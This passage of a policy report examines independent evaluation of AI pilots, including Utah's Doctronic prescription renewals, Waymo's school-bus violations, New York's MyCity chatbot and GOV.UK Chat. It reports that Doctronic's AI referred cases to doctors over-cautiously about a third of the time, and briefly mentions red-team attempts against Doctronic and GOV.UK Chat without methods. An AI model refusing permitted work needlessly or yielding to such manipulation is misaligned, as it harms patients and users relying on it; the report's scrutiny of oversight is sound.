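The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since improved this rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before that group can move to the second phase. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the drug list, doctors will check more than 2,000 renewals in advance. The office also removed two drugs. Butalbital is a barbiturate that can cause dependence, and flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones. Both removals seem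 sensible, but they raise the question of why the drugs were on a list for routine renewal.

### What Doctronic has to report

Doctronic sends the office a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, user complaints and a random sample of cases. The doctors who check the AI's decisions work with Doctronic, so the company supplies both the system and the people who grade it.

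The agreement names the benchmarks for each phase but gives no numbers for them. The first phase measures how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases add measures such as customer satisfaction and speed. These are all process measures, so none shows whether patients stayed healthy.

Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". This rule is much weaker than the one in Kenya, because nobody has to contact patients to ask how they are. Someone who starts bleeding after the AI renews a blood thinner will probably go to an emergency department and may never tell Doctronic.

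After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI and rated the risk in each as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. It used a published scale, which limits its freedom somewhat, but it was still judging the severity of its own errors.

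The same update mentions an outside security test that found the system may be vulnerable to deliberate attempts to trick it. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet and needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

### The five-month figures

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who thought it was right to do so 69% of the time and too cautious the rest of the time. For every 100 requests, that gives:

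| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed | 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | It was right to | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | It was too cautious | 9 |

The six cases in the second row matter most for safety, because in later phases the AI would have sent those renewals to the pharmacy without waiting for a doctor.

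A second doctor then reviewed the recommendations that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could raise this figure but not lower it, because it excluded the renewals that the first doctor had approved. A fairer test would also have sent the second doctor a random sample of those renewals.

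The choice between 91% and 97% could decide whether a pilot moves forward. Utah's newer pilots for diagnosing and treating patients need at least 95% agreement to advance, so Doctronic would fail with 91% and pass with 97%. For a later refill pilot by another company, Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce set the threshold above 98% and then above 99%, which Doctronic would miss with either figure.

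Even perfect agreement could miss errors, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the AI and the doctor could make the same mistake. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, raised this problem at its May meeting. The same month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

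Some press coverage is also confusing. Fierce Healthcare says the second phase checks 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires a check of every case. It also treats the 28% as denials although, as TechTarget explains, the AI was passing them to a human.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often it was too cautious. That would help patients waiting for medicine, but it would also help Doctronic, and the office would have to check that bad approvals didn't rise too. In its data sheet, which TechTarget covered, the office said it wasn't in a hurry to make the system less cautious.

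### The doctors who wanted it stopped

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

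The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have approved the letter in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a unanimous vote to adopt the letter at a public meeting on May 21.

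The state had the better argument about immediate danger, because suspending the pilot would probably prevent little harm while a doctor approves each renewal. But the state medical board was right about the process. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share its benchmark results with the board and had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. It is hard to see why nobody told the board's members before the launch.

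The board isn't neutral either. Most of its members are doctors or physician assistants, whose professions could lose work if an AI takes over renewals. Their concerns may still be right, and doctors are the people most likely to know how a routine renewal can go badly.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, had criticised the pilot's design in JAMA Health Forum in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises the article. Mello found no plans to have the system independently evaluated after launch or to make Doctronic's own findings public. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability for the system. Another concern was losing the visits that expiring prescriptions prompt, during which doctors sometimes catch other health problems.

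The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), citing Mello's article, warned the office that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the medical board to push for strong safeguards.

The office responded to much of this by publishing the five-month figures, setting up a working group with the medical board and beginning an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data, clearer liability terms and stronger requirements on health records among the improvements. The slides also list Mello and a partner at a venture capital firm as members of the office's advisory group.

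The independent review addresses the main weakness if the reviewers can see the raw conversations and contact patients. If they only recalculate agreement rates from Doctronic's files, they will check the arithmetic but learn little about safety.

### An office that promotes and polices

Utah's programme grew quickly. By October 2026 the office listed five companies. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI were renewing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness was offering physical therapy assessments and exercises. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the fifth, Nolla Health, won approval for an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month. Two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). At one point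 the office asked the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals.

The newer agreements are stricter. Two independent doctors must approve each of Nolla's first prescriptions. Any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts the system back under full human review. Outside auditors will examine its decision logs. These improvements suggest that the office learned from its first pilot, but five months of agreement rates on renewals are weak evidence for letting a different AI start new treatments, even for acne.

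The office lists its aims as learning, protecting the public and fostering innovation. In its reply to the medical board, the state denied that it promotes any private company or has a stake in the outcome. But the Utah Department of Commerce had announced the pilot in a press release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the aim was to gather data "to prove out the concept", in the reporter's words rather than the office's, and eventually present it to legislators.

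Combining the two jobs has advantages. The people who negotiate a pilot know its weak points, and an office that can end an agreement at any time, for any reason, has more power than most of the monitors in this section. Utah's office also publishes its agreements in full, and the licensing division must sign each one.

But regulators with this double role have a poor record. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion came first. In Utah, few others could step in if the office were too lenient. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

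A partial fix is to let the office keep running the sandbox and have someone else evaluate it. Utah already does this in a separate sandbox for legal services, where IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, is the independent evaluator. But according to the institute's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* page, the sandbox follows a model that IAALS itself developed, so a poor result could hurt the evaluator's own reputation.

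### Investigators with no power to stop a pilot

Congress also separated these roles in transport. The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulated the industries the board investigated. Congress made the board fully independent in the mid-1970s, reasoning that its investigators might have to find fault with those agencies.

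NTSB investigators can inspect vehicles, subpoena records and question witnesses, and they publish their evidence and a finding on the probable cause. They can't fine a company, order a recall or suspend a permit. Their recommendations aren't binding and take effect only if another agency acts on them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first investigated a death caused by a self-driving test car after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because the software didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers. A short crash report from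 the company would probably have contained little of this.

The NTSB then recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

Even the NTSB needs help from the companies involved in a crash, because its investigators may not be able to interpret the logs alone. It lets companies join the fact-finding as "parties" but keeps them out of the analysis. Parties also may not publish information from the investigation without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California after Tesla released its own account. The party system seems a good compromise, since companies contribute their expertise but don't write the conclusions.

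The NTSB can't replace continuous monitoring, though. It investigates only a small share of road crashes, and a full report often takes more than a year. By then, a robotaxi company may have replaced the software several times.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a similar role by letting the Transport Secretary appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. The inspectors can enter premises and demand information to find out how to reduce the risk of harm, but they don't decide who was to blame. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, which could cover conduct like Cruise's.

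Like the NTSB, the inspectors can't take a vehicle off the road. The Transport Secretary can suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but also runs the department that promotes the industry. The British government has forecast that self-driving vehicles could create 38,000 jobs by 2035. The inspectors are therefore less independent than the NTSB, but they have strong legal powers over evidence. The government planned for the whole system to take effect in the second half of 2027, so it will probably come too late for the first British robotaxi pilots.

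### The school buses in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, exposed one of Waymo's most serious known safety problems while enforcing traffic law, not monitoring a pilot. Its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing while the bus has its stop sign out, and the district uses the footage to fine drivers. In November 2025 the district told Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year.

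No car hit a child, so crash reports would not have included any of these incidents. In one case, according to the district, the car drove on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The Austin footage suggested that the Atlanta incident was not isolated. Waymo claimed to have fixed the problem, but five of the 19 violations happened after it had told the district about a software update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off children, and Waymo refused.

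In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. The bus cameras kept recording violations, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Its preliminary report described a case that month in which a car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no and the car drove past, which the software fix alone could not have prevented.

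The cameras did well on most of the four tests. The district owned the raw footage, anyone watching it could judge what had happened, and Waymo didn't pay for any of it. But the district couldn't stop Waymo's cars and Texas law prevented the city from regulating them, so only Waymo or a state or federal authority could act.

The footage doesn't show whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers. Plenty of people pass stopped buses too, and calculating a rate would require knowing how often Waymo's cars encountered one. The district said that about 98% of drivers who received a fine never received another, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses. That comparison is a little unfair, since one driver encounters far fewer buses than a fleet does. The district may have a small financial interest in finding violations because it collects fines, but video is much harder to exaggerate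 than a written report.

Other pilots could use similar evidence. Pharmacy records can show whether patients return with a corrected prescription, and hospital records show who arrives with a bad drug reaction. Pharmacies and hospitals already keep these records for other reasons, and the company running the pilot doesn't control them.

### Auditors the company pays

Robotaxi companies also hire outsiders to check their safety. In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its remote assistance and its work with emergency services. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to examine the technical causes after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

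Audits like these can be useful because an auditor can see internal procedures that bus cameras can't record, and a testing company that approves everything may eventually lose its reputation. Waymo also had no obligation to commission one. But an audit of a procedure mostly checks whether a company has sensible rules, training and records. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin came about two months after Waymo announced its audit. One mistake doesn't prove that the audit was poor, but it shows that a good procedure doesn't guarantee correct decisions.

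The company usually chooses the auditor, agrees with the auditor on what to examine and decides how much of the report to publish. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment reduced this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. A regulator could do much the same for robotaxis by charging every operator a fee, choosing the auditors itself and sending a second team to repeat some of the checks.

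The same question will soon arise for AI companies more generally, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

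## Who judges whether a government chatbot works?

The agency that commissions a government chatbot usually evaluates it too, often with help from the company that supplies the model. If the chatbot misstates the law or gives someone the wrong deadline, the agency generally doesn't have to report the error to anyone outside the agency. Chatbots have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports, or even an agreed definition of an incident.

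The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents that relies on news coverage. Its entry on New York's chatbot, *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), exists because reporters tested the chatbot. A chatbot that gives equally bad answers but gets no news coverage probably won't appear.

A public chatbot is easier for outsiders to test than a Waymo car, which only Waymo can take apart. Anyone can type a question into a city website and compare the answer with the law.

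### The questions New York's chatbot got wrong

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation ran it on Microsoft's Azure AI service. Nuvalence, a technology company, worked on it with the Department of Small Business Services.

Five months later, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit news site that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions a business owner might ask. They published the results with two local newsrooms in March 2024, in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*.

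| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Do landlords have to accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
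| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, got the last answer when she tested the chatbot after the reporters contacted her. It also told her that landlords could charge any rent they liked, although many homes in the city are rent-stabilised.

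Many of these answers would hurt someone other than the person asking. A landlord who wants to turn away a tenant with a voucher may be glad to hear that it's legal, and the tenant won't see the answer. User ratings are therefore a poor way to find this kind of error.

The chatbot's answers to the same question also varied. One reporter asked about vouchers and got the right answer, but ten of the site's staff asked the same question and all got the wrong one. An official who tried the question only once could have got the right answer and missed the problem.

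The reporters chose their questions, so their results don't measure how often the chatbot was wrong overall. Journalists also have an interest in finding dramatic failures. But they published their questions, so others could repeat the test, and the head of a restaurant trade group had already noticed errors himself. The Markup acknowledged that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on a false answer.

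### How the city responded

City officials had been praising the chatbot until shortly before the story. At a panel that March, the small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, claimed it had "garnered trust". He also mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said this couldn't be allowed to happen to government. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recording of the panel, in which Nuvalence's co-founder recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" That attitude is good for building a product, but the people who hold it shouldn't also judge whether the product works.

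After the story, Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to the Brooklyn Eagle article *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He kept the chatbot online, arguing that the city was finding the problems and would fix them. A spokeswoman for the technology agency said the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers.

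Adams had a point that real users find problems that testers miss. But the city could have found many of these problems by trying the chatbot with a few hundred invited users, as the British government did with its own, or by asking its housing lawyers to test it for an afternoon. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

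The city also added a stronger warning telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning also contradicted the chatbot's purpose, since the city had announced the chatbot as a guide to complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

### The same 50 complaints, as 71% or 2%

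The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years, and in March 2025 the city extended it to general questions about government services. It had no proper outside check until December 30, 2025, when the New York City Comptroller published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025). The comptroller is an elected official who can audit city agencies and doesn't report to the mayor. The audit covered the whole MyCity website, on which the city had spent more than $100 million, and the chatbot was a small part of that site.

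The technology agency told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the agency had calculated this from a count of "prompts recorded" instead of the number of questions people asked. When calculated from the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

Suppose people ask 100 questions, the system records 92 of them, and 88 get an accurate answer. Dividing 88 by the 92 recorded questions gives an accuracy rate of 96%, but dividing it by all 100 gives 88%. The agency had also excluded responses it labelled "Room for Improvement" from its accuracy rate.

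The auditors and the agency had a similar dispute about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 50 of them thumbs-down. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The agency said negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200.

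The agency's figure is less reliable than 71%, because it counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied. But 71% isn't a reliable estimate of how many users were unhappy either, since people with a complaint are probably more likely to click. Users gave feedback on about 3% of questions, so nobody can tell what they thought of the answers to the other 97%.

The auditors also ran their own tests. When they asked twice how a restaurant should put out its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. It could answer a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", which suggests that it would work less well for people still learning English. The auditors warned that they couldn't generalize their test results to all of the chatbot's answers. They also didn't re-mark the agency's sample, so their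 range of 84.8% to 92.7% still depends on the agency's judgement of which answers were accurate.

Brad Lander, the comptroller at the time, had run for mayor that year, so his office had political interests too. But the most damaging numbers came from the agency's own reports. The agency rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for flaws. It said it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

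The technology agency also told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. A pilot is supposed to inform a decision, but this one had run for two years without leading to one, and the "beta" label mostly served to excuse wrong answers.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would close it to save money. The city had taken it down by February 4. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the site's reporting and suggested the cut. Mamdani put the cost at around half a million dollars, close to the nearly $600,000 the city reportedly spent building the chatbot's foundations. He was also trying to blame his predecessor, Adams, for a $12 billion budget gap, and closing a chatbot Adams had championed did him no political harm. The press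 reports and the change of mayor did far more to end the pilot than the city's own evaluation.

### What the British government published about GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service tested its chatbot on invited users before offering it to everyone, and published unfavourable results early. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), it acknowledged that the answers in a late-2023 test weren't accurate enough for a government website, and that the chatbot had sometimes made things up. It also reported that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

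The team returned to this problem in Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), reporting that some users believed the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would notice any mistakes. The team wanted to expand the service, so it deserves credit for publishing these awkward findings. New York's technology agency doesn't seem to have published anything comparable.

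Two public pilots followed. The first began on the web in November 2024 with people who used GOV.UK to run a business. The second ran in the GOV.UK app in October 2025.

| | Late 2023 test | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Up to 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | Not given | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers the team reviewed | A sample | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |
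| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | Not given | 73% |

The claim that 73% of users found the chatbot useful seems to rest on only 45 survey responses. The Government Digital Service lists that number of responses for the app pilot, and it fits both the 73% (33 out of 45) and the 64% satisfaction figure (29 out of 45). Allowing for chance, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, and the sample includes only 7% of the pilot's users.

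Satisfaction in the 2023 test was just under 65%, so the surveys show no clear improvement in two years, although the team's accuracy score rose from 76% to 90%. The comparison is weak because the users and the setting were different, but it is another reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

### What does 90% accuracy mean?

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the six criteria the team uses to mark answers. They include whether an answer follows GOV.UK content, gets the facts right and leaves nothing out. Another criterion, "reputational safety", means avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate content, which protects the government as well as the user.

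Human experts and a language model each mark some of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and if the marker is also a Claude model, it may miss the same mistakes. *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025), the official transparency record, confirms that the chatbot's own team does the evaluation and that the test questions and model answers aren't public. Anthropic gave the team advice and engineering support.

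As in New York, the success rate depends on which questions are counted. The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Refusing to answer is much safer than giving a wrong answer, so the two failures shouldn't count equally, but both leave a person asking about childcare support without the information they need.

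GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy is also close to the 84.8% to 92.7% that auditors calculated for MyCity, a chatbot that the city's mayor called unusable. GOV.UK Chat is probably the better product, since its team uses a strict definition of accuracy under which an incomplete answer can fail. But we can't tell this by comparing the figures, because each agency set its own definition.

The British team adds that its scores are in line with industry benchmarks and its chatbot beats popular AI assistants on questions about government. The team doesn't name the benchmarks or publish the comparison. The older transparency record went further, describing the chatbot as "beating industry standards".

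According to the same record, the chatbot in the web pilot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only "comparable to" using the site's search box. The Government Digital Service later led its summary of the pilots with the finding that the chatbot was a faster way to get answers, without mentioning search. The comparison with search matters most because search is the main alternative for most people.

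Outside checks have mostly covered security. A published accuracy figure from the "independent evaluation" that Lloyd mentioned to Parliament is hard to find. The AI Security Institute usefully tried to make the chatbot misbehave. Users made 508 such attempts during the two pilots, and the team reports that its safeguards stopped them all. However, the team can only count the attempts it noticed, and zero successes in 508 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%.

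The service opened to a much larger group when it appeared quietly in the app on March 26, 2026, and it officially launched there on May 14. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that performance had stayed at the level of the pilot. If so, as many as 1,500 answers may have fallen short of the team's standard. Many of them were probably just incomplete, but the published figures don't show how many could have cost somebody money.

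The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users in May, and they can choose whether to turn the chatbot on (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). At its launch the chatbot wasn't on the GOV.UK website, which far more people use. In August the team was still calling it "experimental" (Government Digital Service, 2026, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*).

### Did Copilot save civil servants 26 minutes a day?

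The British government has also tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, on its own staff. These trials measured productivity, not safety. Two evaluations conducted in the same months reached quite different conclusions because they measured different things.

The Government Digital Service ran the larger trial in 12 government organisations from October to December 2024. It reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days a year. The Department for Business and Trade did its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and found no evidence that Copilot had made staff more productive.

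| | Cross-government trial | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000, about 70% to volunteers and 30% at random |
| Main source | Survey with 7,115 responses (36%) | One-week diary with a 32% response rate |
| How it measured time | Staff estimated their average daily saving | Staff logged each task and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot |
| Checks | Usage data and five focus groups | Usage data, 11 observed task sessions and interviews with colleagues who had no licence |
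| Satisfaction | 7.7 out of 10 | 72% satisfied or very satisfied |
| Headline | 26 minutes saved a day | Small time savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |

The 26-minute figure comes from asking people to pick a range, such as "none or less than 5 minutes" or "more than an hour", and averaging the midpoints. Few people know how long an email would have taken them without help. Those who liked the tool may also have been more likely to respond to the survey. If the 64% of licence holders who didn't respond had saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too harsh, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't respond.

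The Department for Business and Trade also relied on staff estimates, but unlike the larger survey, it subtracted the time people spent using Copilot for tasks they would otherwise have skipped or producing output they threw away. Suppose a civil servant saves 10 minutes on an email and 15 on a meeting summary, then spends 15 minutes generating a picture that nobody needs. A survey might record a saving of 25 minutes, but the department's method gives 10.

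Tasks like scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* notes that staff made slides about seven minutes faster, but that the slides were worse and needed correcting.

The department's evaluation doesn't show that Copilot is useless. Its comparison group of six people in a focus group and five who did observed tasks was far too small to detect a modest gain in productivity. The department had given about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff, and could have run a fairer test than either evaluation by comparing all of them with similar staff who weren't chosen.

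A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial*, did compare users with non-users and found benefits. But the department hadn't assigned the licences at random or measured either group beforehand, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*.

Government staff carried out both of the first two evaluations, so a difference in independence can't explain the gap between them. The Government Digital Service had more reason to want a good result, because it ran its trial as part of a drive to get the public sector to adopt AI. But its report says that the savings were self-reported and that readers should treat them with care.

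That caution soon disappeared. A minister described the method as "robust" in a statement to the UK Parliament (2025). Microsoft advertised the 26 minutes as time spent on "delivering what matters", and invited people to a webinar where it would present the findings with the Government Digital Service (Microsoft, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*). Microsoft has little reason to promote the smaller study because it sells Copilot.

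### Rules that make an exception for pilots

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. These are roughly systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone who didn't develop the system review that assessment, and monitor the system afterwards.

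Pilots can be exempt from the safeguards if the agency keeps them small and short and its chief AI officer approves and tracks them. People should be able to choose whether to take part where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practical.

This makes sense because an agency can't have much evidence about a system before trying it, and heavy paperwork might discourage small, careful trials. But independent review is cheapest and most useful during a pilot, before an agency has spent much money or made promises. An agency could also keep calling a system a pilot, as New York did for more than two years, although the federal time limit on pilots should make that harder.

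The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it wouldn't have covered MyCity. It might not cover a federal chatbot that only provides information either, since the chatbot leaves decisions to its users, such as a landlord who reads a wrong answer.

Checks can also weaken after a pilot ends. Britain's Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to answer caseworkers' questions about policy on different countries. Its own evaluation, published in April 2025, found that 9% of the summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or incomplete, and the department removed them. It rolled out the summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

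Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that spot checks since then have found a higher error rate than the pilot did. Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and the department has no plans for an independent audit. Open Rights Group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, so it has a stake in finding faults. But its evidence comes mostly from ministers' answers to MPs and from freedom of information requests, and the Home Office could easily rebut it by publishing the results of its checks.

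### How many answers would an outsider have to read?

An outside checker doesn't need to read everything. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a harmful error, such as a wrong deadline for claiming a benefit. The checker reads a random sample and wants to be 95% confident of getting within a chosen margin of the true rate. The number of answers to read is about

1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

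where p is the error rate and m is the margin. For a rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01², or about 750 answers. The checker would expect to find around 15 harmful ones.

| True rate of harmful errors | Range the checker wants | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% to 3% | About 750 |
| 2% | 1.5% to 2.5% | About 3,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.3% | About 7,700 |

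At five minutes each, reviewing 750 answers would take one person about 63 hours, or less than two weeks' work. The British team reviewed 1,338 answers in its app pilot. If it had also recorded whether each faulty answer might have hurt somebody, it could have estimated a 2% rate of such answers to within about 0.75 percentage points, provided the sample was random.

A checker needs to check about 750 answers whether the chatbot has answered 50,000 questions or 5 million, so the Home Office's 0.3% isn't necessarily too low. If the department produced 10,000 summaries, 0.3% would be only 30, far too few to measure an error rate of a few per cent. If it produced a million, 0.3% would be 3,000, which is plenty if they were picked at random.

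The sample has to be drawn at random from questions that real users asked. The Markup's questions couldn't give an overall error rate because the reporters picked topics where a wrong answer would matter. A checker who cares most about rare but serious errors could sample more answers on topics such as benefits and immigration, then adjust for this when calculating the overall rate.

If the checker wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, that adds about 7 false alarms to the 15 real errors and raises the estimated rate from 2% to 3%. A second person, ideally one who knows the relevant law, should therefore recheck every flagged answer. Even a perfect check would be a process measure, like the ratings of clinicians' notes in Kenya, because it wouldn't show whether anyone had acted on the bad answers.

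The checker also needs the agency to keep the data and hand it over. The British team stores questions and answers for 12 months and tries to screen out personal details, so it could give an outsider a random sample fairly easily. New York promised on its chatbot page to delete most data within 30 days, which protected users' privacy but would have left little for an auditor who arrived two months later.
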